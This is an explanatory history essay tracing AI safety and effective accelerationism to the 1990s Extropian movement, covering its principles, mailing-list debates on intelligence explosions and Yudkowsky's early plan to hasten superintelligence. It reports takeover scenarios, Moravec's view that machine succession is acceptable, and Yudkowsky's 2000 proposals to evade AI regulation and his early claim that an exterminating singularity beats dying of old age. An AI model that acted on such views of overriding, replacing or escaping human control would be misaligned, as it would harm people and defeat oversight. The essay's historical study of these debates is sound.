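# The shared Extropian ancestry of AI safety and effective accelerationism

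## The two camps and the movement they are traced to

Since the early 2020s, two movements have argued over how fast people should build artificial intelligence. One grew out of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing grave harm, and its members want governments to slow or stop the most ambitious work. The other is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Its followers want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Several writers, and some of the people involved, trace both movements to the Extropians, a small techno-optimist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that combined libertarian politics with hopes of defeating ageing and building superhuman minds.

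*The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention released on 6 November 2025, makes the claim most bluntly. An interviewer suggested to Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, that the doomers and the accelerationists share a common origin. "Doomer" is the opponents' word for someone who thinks that superintelligence built by present methods would probably kill everyone. Leahy agreed and went further, saying that ChatGPT, the race to build more powerful machines and the alarm about that race all descend from one odd group of futurists. *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) had already described much of the same ancestry. It traces cryptocurrencies, modern thinking about AI, the rationalist community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to the Extropians' mailing list.

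The podcast's evidence is lopsided, though, because it concerns only the pasts of people who are now in the safety camp. Its reporters show that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping AI, was an Extropian as a teenager and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible before he changed his mind. Leahy adds that he was an accelerationist between about 16 and 19, and compares it to an emo phase. Nobody in the episode names a present-day effective accelerationist who posted to the Extropians' list or learned from it. The episode uses "accelerationist" for anyone who ever wanted AI quickly, which can make a young Yudkowsky seem linked to a movement that appeared more than twenty years later, without any evidence of contact between them.

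### What each camp asks for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence (also ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds them. The safety camp's strongest demands concern superintelligence, not today's chatbots. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, asks lawmakers to announce their support for "an international treaty banning the race towards superintelligence". He would leave self-driving cars, medical research and even the current ChatGPT alone. Leahy wants a law making it a crime for companies or individuals even to try to build superintelligence, much as the law forbids people to make explosives in the back yard.

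The interviewer relays an opposing argument from a man he doesn't name. The man points out that manufacturers didn't wait until the first cars were totally safe to put them on the road, and that people only found out afterward that turn signals and seat belts would help. On this view, halting AI until researchers can prove it safe would be a mistake, because much of the knowledge that makes a technology safe comes from using it. Soares answers that the comparison fails because the world is loading every man, woman and child into the first car and driving at a cliff.

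The central disagreement is whether people would survive the mistake they are supposed to learn from. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential, and trial and error cannot deal with it because nobody would be left to correct the error. Someone who thinks superintelligence carries such a risk can accept that trial and error worked for the seat belt and still want a ban, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see only the drawbacks of waiting. Soares still calls himself a techno-optimist, and favours nuclear power and supersonic passenger jets. He disagrees with the accelerationists about one technology, which is part of why a common ancestry is plausible.

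### The Extropians

Two graduate students, Max More and Tom Bell, started the movement. More, born Max O'Connor in Britain, earned a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and, according to his website, went to the University of Southern California on a philosophy fellowship in 1987. Bell, who later became a law professor, wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. He coined the word "extropy" in January 1988, according to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, and the two published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, that year.

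The word "extropy" is a play on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. Extropy Institute defined it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement", and added that it was only a metaphor. Extropian philosophy was a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for a milder idea, in which humans remained human. More gave it its present sense in the magazine in 1990, when he described the aim as becoming posthuman, free of the constraints that evolution had built into the species. Many Extropians signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. More made his own arrangements in 1986 and was still wearing his cryonics dog tag when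 the podcast's reporters interviewed him.

Sources close to the founders give three founding dates for the Extropy Institute, the non-profit that grew up around the magazine. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gave 1992. Vita-More (2006), in *Extropy Institute's Future*, gave 1990, and the Institute's FAQ gives 1988, the year the magazine began. The 1992 date comes from the oldest of the three documents, and Bostrom (2005) also uses it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The later accounts may count from an earlier, less formal start. The difference matters mainly as a warning about the movement's recollections of its own history, on which much of what follows relies.

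More's 1997 statement listed six principles that members affirmed: boundless improvement, self-transformation, self-ownership, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Dynamic optimism meant choosing to expect good outcomes as motivation to work for them. Spontaneous order, the idea that markets and other unplanned systems organise society better than planners do, gave the early movement what Bostrom calls "a clear libertarian flavor". More later replaced spontaneous order with "open society", a broader principle against authoritarian control. The FAQ accordingly allows some disagreement about the size of the state, including whether it should fund basic science, but rules out socialist, fascist and theocratic Extropians.

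The Extropian movement was small. *The Subculture*, a chapter of Aaron van Wirdum's *The Genesis Book*, describes how it grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990, with a special handshake and a fashion for adopting new surnames. In 1997 More counted 165 people at the third conference. Membership cost $95 a year, or $30 for students, and included a newsletter and a subscription to the email list.

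That list, which dates from 1991, probably mattered more than anything else the Institute did. Bostrom thinks so, and recalls that in the mid-1990s many people met transhumanist ideas there for the first time. He also remarks that some regulars of the list and the conferences liked to discuss the future but "were not necessarily joiners". The conferences brought the talkers together with established scientists. Machine intelligence was on the programme from the start, as the Extropy Institute's own record of the five meetings shows:

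| Year and place | Keynote speaker | Machine intelligence on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Moravec's keynote, "The Age of Robots" |
| 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research | Minsky's keynote on Freud as an AI theorist |
| 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler, theorist of nanotechnology | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity, with Minsky and Robin Hanson |
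| 1999, Berkeley | Max More | Panel on "convergent or divergent" superintelligence, with More and Anders Sandberg |
| 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | Panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky and Sandberg |

The singularity discussed by the 1997 panel is a projected period in which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea. In a 1993 paper, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge spoke at the 1999 conference. The Extropians never agreed about his prediction, and according to the FAQ, some transhumanists did not find the idea of a singularity useful at all.

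The 2001 programme reflects the concerns of both later camps. In its introduction, the organisers attacked opponents of biotechnology and other research, judged their "messages of doom" to be anything from innocently mistaken to "ethically abhorrent", and announced a cultural counter-offensive. They also conceded there that artificial intelligence had dangers, and they scheduled a panel on how to make superintelligence friendly. The sponsors included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research charity that Yudkowsky had helped to found.

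Several people from this circle reappear in the debate of the 2020s. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer who married More, became the Institute's president. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden who wrote on extending human memory and intelligence, and Robin Hanson became a well-known economist. The technologist Perry Metzger also belonged to the movement. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later brought superintelligence to a general readership, was on the list by 1997. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, posted that October, Bostrom (1997) counted the existing transhumanist groups, from Sweden to Boston, and mentioned that he would meet David Pearce that Sunday to plan a British one. Early in 1998 Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any politics and meant to be more academically respectable. Bostrom therefore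 wrote his history of the Extropians as a participant who had left to start something else, though it is generous to More and to the list.

Yudkowsky's debt to the Extropians included practical knowledge of how to run a movement. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology organisation, where their first money came from, how they found volunteers and when they incorporated. He told readers they could guess why he wanted to know. Less than two years later, his own institute helped pay for an Extropian conference.

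The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. In her letter of 3 May, Vita-More told members that the board had voted unanimously to close it because its mission was "essentially completed". The website would become a library, and the founders would turn to promoting the proactionary principle, More's rule that people should be presumed free to innovate and that decisions to restrict a technology should weigh what would be lost as well as the technology's dangers. *Chapter's End*, written by a sympathetic outsider for Fight Aging!, said the announcement made official an end that had really come a few years before, when it became clear that the Institute did not intend to expand as Foresight had.

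### Membership, transmission and resemblance

To say that two movements "descend" from the Extropians can mean at least three things, and each needs its own sort of proof.

Membership means that the same people took part in both. Dated posts and conference programmes can establish this, and they do for Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Founders' recollections are weaker evidence. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More responded to a suggestion that the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. He credited people in the community with creating Bitcoin and developing "AI and neural nets". Nobody has established who created Bitcoin, although several Extropians are candidates, and Minsky was working on AI three decades before the magazine existed. A member's achievements belong to the movement only if it contributed to them. The podcast's reporters also place Julian Assange,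 the founder of WikiLeaks, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on the list, but their presence there does not show whether the movement contributed to their work.

Transmission means that someone took ideas from Extropian texts, or from a person who had, without needing to meet anyone. The proof is an acknowledgement, a quotation or distinctive vocabulary. More reports that Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*. Leahy's case is less direct. He dropped his accelerationism after reading a blog post in which Yudkowsky argued that something super smart would probably be hard to control. This still counts as transmission from the list through Yudkowsky, although the idea Leahy took from him was Yudkowsky's objection to his own earlier enthusiasm.

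Resemblance, in which two groups reach similar ideas separately, is easy to mistake for ancestry. F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, was teaching an optimistic futurism in New York in the 1960s, long before the Extropians existed. He became involved with them later, speaking at their second conference, and van Wirdum even counts him as the Institute's third founder. Groups can also resemble each other because they drew on the same sources. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine repeatedly improves its own intelligence, in 1965, and Vinge's paper was publicly available. An accelerationist of 2022 who expects machines to surpass people and welcomes it may have got the expectation from Good, Vinge or a science-fiction novel, without any influence from the Extropians.

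## What the Extropians of the 1990s believed about machine intelligence

Max More wrote and kept revising the Extropians' official creed, the Extropian Principles, but it contains very little about artificial intelligence. Members argued about AI on the movement's mailing list and in a set of comments that Robin Hanson gathered in 1998. They disagreed about how fast machines would improve, whether the machines would take over, and whether people should mind if they did.

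### The Extropian Principles

The Extropian Principles changed considerably during the 1990s. In a message that More answered in August 1996, the programmer Hal Finney recalled that the 1991 Principles had included neither technology nor spontaneous order, only something called "Cooperative Diversity". The wiki page *Principles of Extropy* records that by version 2.5 there were five headings, whose initials spelled BEST DO IT SO. Version 2.5 came after a version dated August 1992 and before version 2.6 of 1995, which kept the same headings.

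Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and spreading into the universe. Self-Transformation meant improving oneself morally, mentally and physically through critical thinking and experiment. Intelligent Technology meant using science to overcome the limits that biology, culture and environment impose. Dynamic Optimism meant a working optimism, and Spontaneous Order meant trust in unplanned systems. Both ideas also appear in More's 1997 list. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) revised these five principles and added two more.

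| Versions 2.5 and 2.6 | Version 3.0 (1998) | What More changed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Dropped an attack on "apocalyptic environmentalism"; added the aim of steering between complacence and recklessness |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Stopped mentioning uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Changed the name, to stress action over waiting |
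| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Added to the definition that technology is a means and not an end in itself |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | Put free speech, experiment and the rule of law where the free market had been |
| Part of Self-Transformation | Self-Direction | Gave personal responsibility and freedom from coercion their own heading |
| Part of Self-Transformation | Rational Thinking | Gave critical inquiry and the admission of error their own heading |

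An accelerationist can find support in either version. More wrote that a well-working economy prevents "any need for a brake on growth and progress", and that no group of experts can understand and control a whole society. He also objected to people imposing their own judgement of what is safe. But there he was writing about self-experimentation, such as taking an untested drug, where people choose the risk for themselves. His objection doesn't obviously cover a company whose experiment could harm everybody else.

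The safety camp has less to quote, and most of it comes from 1998. Version 3.0 favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence More promises not to stifle advancement or shrink from the unfamiliar, and he soon describes Extropians as "surging ahead". More useful to the safety camp is the principle of Rational Thinking, under which all beliefs are fallible and members should readily admit error. An Extropian who came to think that superintelligence was dangerous could therefore say so without rejecting the Principles. The statement that technology isn't an end in itself also counts against anyone who values technological growth for its own sake. On policy, though, the Principles are much closer to the accelerationists. AI appears in version 3.0 only as the tenth of fifteen technologies that More expected to speed up change.

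Spontaneous order has the most complicated history of the five. More (1991) introduced it in *Order Without Orderers* as a restraint on transhumanists. He argued that because they wanted to remake the human condition, they had to think about "appropriate constraints on the pursuit of our goals", including respect for unplanned orders. By 1995 the idea had become a defence of the free market, and More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that discoveries about self-organising systems supported his economics. The *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* drew a harsher lesson from evolution, that people must let selection take place if they want progress.

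Members objected to this on the list. In July 1996 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought it unwise to link libertarianism with technology and freedom to the exclusion of other politics, and asked whether complexity science hadn't taught them that things were not so simple. That September, in an exchange with More, Anders Sandberg pointed out that spontaneous order had implications for AI as well, since the brain is a complex system that nobody planned. More had already announced in August that he would drop the principle of spontaneous order, partly because it might imply that Extropians liked "*all* spontaneous orders and their products". But the draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) that he posted on 4 September 1998 still had the old heading, and he did not report replacing it with Open Society until 21 October.

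His reason applies directly to AI, although he wasn't writing about AI at the time. A race among companies to build more capable machines is a spontaneous order in the ordinary sense, because nobody directs it. By More's own account in 1996, that alone doesn't show that an Extropian should welcome the result.

### Self-improving machines on the mailing list

The list's public archive begins in 1996, so it lacks the first five years of discussion. It holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors. The figure of 256,000 includes the successor list, whose messages are mostly from a later period. The early posts may not have been meant for the public. A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking about AI, was puzzled to hear that posts from before 1998 were supposed to be private.

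The writer Maxwell Tabarrok went through the 1996 threads and said in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) that he was constantly surprised by how much members had already covered of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk. They were therefore discussing these ideas long before the public heard of them.

Self-improvement was already a familiar argument by then. A subscriber's message of November 1996, *Nanotechnology*, set it out in a few numbered steps. Computers double in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, they should double every eighteen *subjective* months, meaning months as the machines experience them. Suppose, then, that machines match human researchers today. The first doubling takes eighteen months, but the researchers now run twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The total is

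18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years, the figure given in the message. Even if the pattern held for only ten doublings, computers would become about a thousand times as powerful within that time.

The calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. If each took twice as much, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and a doubling would still take eighteen months. Hanson made this objection in 1998, arguing that engineers start with the easiest improvements. He said that for decades better computers had made chip designers more productive without speeding up the doubling of chip power, because the chips had become harder to design.

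Other members distrusted the method itself. In *PREDICTION*, a December 1996 message, a subscriber quoted an old forecast that computers might have as many circuits as the brain by 1970, and that engineers would then face the question of whether such machines think. He replied that the estimate of the brain's circuits was guesswork, and that human-level AI had not existed in 1970 and still did not exist in 1996. His example shows that a forecaster can be roughly right about the direction of hardware without knowing when a machine will think.

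Mindplex's *An extropian festival* recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky as one of those who argued for a fast intelligence explosion. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, a member of the list, proposed a pamphlet to introduce outsiders to the Singularity. He thought the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to grasp. Finney replied on 30 November that Vernor Vinge had coined the term for runaway intelligence in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*.

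### Vinge's argument and the comments of 1998

Vinge's 1993 paper was the common text in these debates. He saw several possible routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer or a network that wakes up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first, he expected progress to speed up sharply, because a more intelligent mind can work out the consequences of an idea faster than evolution or human trial and error can. He thought the change might take a month or two, or less.

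Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely faster than ours from one that is different in kind, since a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. A mind of the second kind would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish, so he called the singularity an "opaque wall across the future". He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He also doubted that a ban would work, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The safety camp later took up the danger, and opponents of a pause took up his doubt about bans.

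Hanson asked writers and scientists to respond, and several of the best replies came from Extropians. His own was among the most sceptical. He argued that improvements get harder, and that a one-off gain in intelligence gives the economy a one-off boost rather than permanently faster growth. He also rejected the goldfish comparison. Goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, he said, but people have language and general reasoning, and can learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible.

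More accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted that the Singularity Vinge predicted would follow. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists haven't yet managed to make anybody much smarter. A faster mind would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would therefore change the world gradually. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and he thought the most likely route was a closer integration of people and machines.

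Nick Bostrom divided Vinge's idea into three claims: that progress would become nearly vertical, that superintelligence would arise, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. He was willing to consider the first two but argued against the third. If a superintelligence had great power over the world, he argued, the best way to predict the future would be to find out its goals, which would depend on the people who built it. He called this the track hypothesis because once a set of values had won, history would stay on the track those values set.

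Bostrom also thought it a mistake to expect a superintelligence to rebel in favour of some worthier goal, since it need not have a human psychology. It might be content to turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a thing, and wrote that it could get unintended values only if its makers made a serious mistake. People in today's safety camp would accept nearly all of this, but they think building superintelligence by present methods would probably result in that mistake.

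More and Bostrom disagreed most sharply about nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials atom by atom. More expected gradual change unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence, in which case a mind could rebuild its surroundings without waiting for slower human organisations. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could probably develop nanotechnology quickly by itself. If he was right, the slowness of firms and institutions, the main support for More's surge, might protect people only briefly. Neither had direct evidence, and how far a very intelligent machine would depend on human cooperation is still central to the dispute.

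The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would take control at all. He argued that very intelligent beings need not want power, and gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the measure, because they mostly occupy different niches. Machines might likewise want things that people don't compete for. People do kill bacteria that get in their way, so the comparison is only partly reassuring, but it is enough to support Nielsen's limited claim that domination is uncertain.

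David Brin, a science-fiction novelist outside the movement's inner circle, wrote that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. This reason to hope for a singularity had little to do with enthusiasm for machines. He wanted that growth to come with openness and mutual accountability, so people who want no oversight can't easily claim him as an ally.

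The argument continued on the list that September. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two posts by Vinge himself. In one exchange, Finney and Hanson (1998) discussed what fast progress would do to a society that couldn't absorb it. Finney imagined "social shear", in which some people push forward as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Sandberg worried that if new technologies arrive faster than they spread, one small group could become totally dominant, though he noted that technologies such as the mobile phone were spreading faster than earlier ones had. Both dangers come from differences between people and increase with the speed of progress, and neither requires the machines themselves to be hostile.

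### Mind children or a merger

In his book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. People would pass on their knowledge and culture to the machines, as parents pass on genes to their children, and the machines would then outgrow them. On this view, it would be no more a disaster for machines to eventually take over than for one generation of a family to succeed another.

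Moravec also set out a practical programme in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*. He expected computer hardware to match and exceed human intelligence in less than fifty years, but thought the software would be harder. He considered robotics the quickest way forward, because copying the nervous system was slow and conventional AI had imitated only about a millionth of what was needed. More put Moravec's *Mind Children* among the ten books he recommended first to newcomers, though he added that inclusion didn't imply full agreement with the Principles.

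The Principles lend some support to Moravec. In 1998 More called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". A reader who cares mainly about the growth of intelligence may conclude that it doesn't matter much whether people or their machines carry it on. In his essay *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel accused the Extropians of wanting to get rid of governments and eventually humanity.

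That accusation fits Moravec's picture better than More's. Under "Intelligent Technology", More wrote that people would evolve alongside their machines and finally integrate them "into ourselves in a posthuman synthesis". Version 2.6 had been more specific and listed uploading among the long-term ways to conquer death. For most Extropians this was the main goal, and they were unlikely to be consoled by machine descendants if they died themselves. One who spoke to The Observer (1995) was already thinking about the body he wanted after his upload. More told the Ottawa Citizen that Extropians cared about the environment for their own sake, not their grandchildren's, because they intended to be alive to live in it.

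Marvin Minsky came close to joining the two views. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* he argued that people would still wear out even if every disease were cured, because cells make too many kinds of random error for any low-level repair scheme to correct them all. He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. If bodies are bound to fail, people who want to live indefinitely have a strong reason to become machines, and the robots that inherit the Earth could then be the same individuals as the people they replace.

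Whether they really would be the same depends on what makes a person. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, wrote that changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it. He called this "death forward", and his remedy was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. Someone who accepts this can regard a gradual change into a machine as survival, where others would see a person dying and a machine taking their place. But even on Chislenko's view, Moravec's machines wouldn't continue any particular person's life, because they would learn from human culture without being continuous with any one person's mind.

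### The dated predictions

In 1995, seven Extropians, among them Eric Drexler and the digital-money pioneer Nick Szabo, put dates on some of these hopes. Tabarrok's second piece reviews their best estimates for when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be eating asteroids. Seven prominent members are too few to represent the whole list, but readers can check their forecasts against the years they gave.

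The forecasters may have had a personal interest in their predictions. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the roboticist Rodney Brooks's recollection of a 1993 talk by the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the downloading of minds into silicon, and compared each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the dates matched in every case. His account doesn't say how many people she included or how closely the dates matched, so it can't be used to measure the possible bias. Such a bias is most relevant to predictions of uploading, from which the forecaster hopes to benefit, and less relevant to predictions of catastrophe.

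Forecasts of machine intelligence from the same years have held up better than the timing of the asteroid eaters would suggest. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would probably arrive by 2030, and Moravec's fifty years run until 2043. Both dates are still ahead, so neither man has been proved wrong yet. But the forecast for 1970 was off by decades, so the success of one trend line is little evidence that the next will hold.

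### What the list left open

By the end of the decade the Extropians had no agreed view on whether it would be acceptable for machines to replace people. The principle of Self-Direction rules out forcing a change on anyone, so it would rule out a takeover by machines. It is less clear how it applies to a future in which most people choose to become posthuman and the rest live among much more powerful neighbours. Everyone would have chosen freely, but those who declined might still lose control of their lives, which is roughly what Finney and Sandberg feared.

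The Extropians also did not settle whether an unplanned order is a safe way to produce AI. Markets and competition select for what sells and survives, which could favour machines whose values nobody would have chosen. Chislenko supported markets and wanted the future to resemble a free-market society of minds, with many goals and no coercion. Yet he thought somebody would have to design "sophisticated balancing mechanisms and safeguards" before such a world could safely run itself, and that without research into them people might get a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg" instead.

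The hardest question was whether others may stop someone from building a machine intelligence. Max More opposed coercion by self-appointed authorities and would have distrusted a government office with the power to forbid research. But he also opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and favoured the rule of law over arbitrary rule. A private laboratory with the first superintelligence could become such a concentration, and the Extropian Principles don't specify who may intervene to prevent that.

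## From hastening the singularity to designing Friendly AI, 1996 to 2005

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a member of the Extropians' list, thought that nobody should stop a laboratory from building the first superintelligence. He argued that people ought to create a mind smarter than their own as fast as they could, and he planned to write it himself. By 2004 he was working on how to make such a mind benevolent, and much later he called for a worldwide ban on building one. His early writings are dated, so readers can check which of his views changed and roughly when.

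Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and joined the list at 15 or 16. Max More told The Last Invention that Yudkowsky posted in the middle of the night because his parents couldn't know about it, and that he once visited More and Natasha Vita-More in California in full Orthodox Jewish dress. In a 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky described opening a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* and reading on page 47 that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

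### The case for speed

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in *Sites*. The essay was meant to force readers to see how incomprehensible a smarter mind would be, and it offered an Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Papworth (2005) copied the essay's opening into her blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The opening describes the same series of ever-shorter doublings that another subscriber posted to the list that month, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of eighteen months, so the total is four years instead of three. The version online in 2005 gave 2021 as the date, and Yudkowsky added that he'd like to do it sooner. This reminded Papworth of the joke forecast that Elvis impersonators will make up a third of the world's population by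 2019.

The word "interim" matters more than the date. Someone who doesn't know what is ultimately worth doing can still try to build a mind clever enough to find out, and until then that is the thing to do. Yudkowsky spelled out the rest of the argument in two long documents that he published on 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined a singularitarian as a person who works to bring about greater-than-human intelligence, where the older definition had required only a belief that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, explained how to do it. Taken together, the two documents rest on four premises:

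1. A mind much smarter than ours would also be better at finding the right values, and would act on them.
2. About 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could put a stop to it.
3. Sooner or later someone will create either a superintelligence or a weapon capable of killing everybody.
4. Attempts to hold technology back fail, and make the eventual outcome worse.

If all four are true, people should build a superintelligence as soon as possible.

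The deaths come to about 55 million a year, and Yudkowsky had a personal stake, since all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to live until the machines arrived. The weapon he had in mind was nanotechnology, which he thought would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet. The Plan therefore proposed what he called a seed AI, a program that begins less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to improve itself further. The target was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. He stressed that these were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, and that 2010 was not the most likely date. If nanotechnology came first anyway, he proposed self-sufficient survival stations in space, away from the fighting, so that somebody would be left to write an AI later.

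The practical plan was more modest than the goal. Programmers around the world would improve a shared, open-source AI, which would at first be useful for helping people write and debug software. Yudkowsky thought a machine intelligence would be naturally suited to working with source code, whereas people have no part of the brain for it and program rather as a blind man paints. He guessed that $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years.

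He defended the fourth premise under the heading of Nonsuppression. He argued that banning a technology in the democracies would hand it to rogue states and terrorists. Technophobia also spreads, so a law on nanotechnology safety would soon become a law on everything else, including AI. Technology enthusiasts also faced a prisoner's dilemma. For everyone who loves one technology and thinks another will destroy the world, there is probably somebody who believes the reverse, and if each tries to sabotage the other, both lose to people with less foresight. Last, he appealed to humility, saying he couldn't presume to know better than the people developing a technology he feared. He made an exception for stopping the spread of a dangerous technology once it existed, as with nuclear weapons.

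The Plan went much further, saying that Singularitarians should oppose any regulation of AI and evade it if it passed. They should be ready to move the project to Australia or China, keep copies of their work offshore, and, if AI were banned completely, accept encrypted code from anonymous contributors. Yudkowsky, who now wants a ban on AI, wrote about defying one more thoroughly than most effective accelerationists have.

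### The premise about values

Yudkowsky wrote far less in the Plan about the machine's goals. He wrote that the seed AI would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next", but he had no proposal for influencing that decision.

He gave his reason in the Principles, where he recalled having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He had thought that people keep discovering arguments that show their ancestors were wrong, and that at least as many remain to be discovered. On this view, if our species is too young to know on what grounds to choose, the best it can do is create a mind that does know. The argument has some force, since moral opinion has changed as people have learned more. But it shows only that a smarter mind could work out what is right, and such a mind might not care about the answer.

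He did consider that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up into spare atoms. Two beliefs kept this from slowing him down. First, he thought the machines might be right to do so, and that people who understood the issues would agree with them. Even a singularity certain to exterminate humanity struck him as "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". Second, he thought delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". If superintelligences are bound to be kind, or bound not to be, careful design can't change the outcome, and more people die during the delay.

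His own method for making decisions shows how much depended on this. An appendix to the Plan tells the reader to start from a goal, list the possible futures, and score each action:

value of an action = sum over futures of (probability of the future, given the action) × (how far that future meets the goal)

Yudkowsky gave the example of two actions. The first has a 30% probability of leading to nanowar and a 50% probability of leading to the Singularity. For the second, the probabilities are 20% and 45%. He didn't say which was better. If the Singularity counts as 1 and nanowar as 0, the first has the higher expected value, 0.50 against 0.45. If nanowar counts as −1, the second does, 0.25 against 0.20. Both calculations treat "the Singularity" as one outcome with one value.

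Suppose a good result requires superintelligence to arrive before nanowar, with probability *s*, and to turn out benevolent, with probability *q*, so that the chance of a good result is *s* × *q*. If *q* is the same no matter who builds the machine or how quickly, hurrying improves the chance of a good result by raising *s*. But if benevolence depends on design work that takes time, hurrying can raise *s* and lower *q*. To use invented numbers, if hurrying raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 but cut *q* from 0.6 to 0.4, the chance of a good result would fall from 0.30 to 0.28. Someone who thought benevolence depended on such work could therefore reasonably want to go slower, even if they held every other belief in the Plan.

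### Why intelligence does not supply the goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Nick Bostrom later named it, replaced the first premise. It says that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky helped make it precise by treating intelligence as a kind of efficiency. His definition, which Muehlhauser (2012) adopted, divides an agent's optimization power (its ability to steer the world toward what it prefers) by the resources it uses. The definition takes the agent's preferences as given. For example, a chess program that gets stronger finds better ways to win without any change in its goal.

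The formula in the Plan had the same structure. It began with "a goal (or set of goals)" and contained no step that improved the goals. An agent that follows it has a reason to keep its current goals, because it uses them to judge every future, including one in which it has replaced them. Someone who wants to relieve suffering would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to it, and greater intelligence would only make him better at predicting the pill's effects.

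If that is right, a powerful machine is dangerous even without being hostile. Yudkowsky told The Last Invention that such a machine would kill people because the universe it most prefers uses their atoms for something else. Its makers must therefore deliberately design it to care about people. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine designed to stay benevolent while improving itself.

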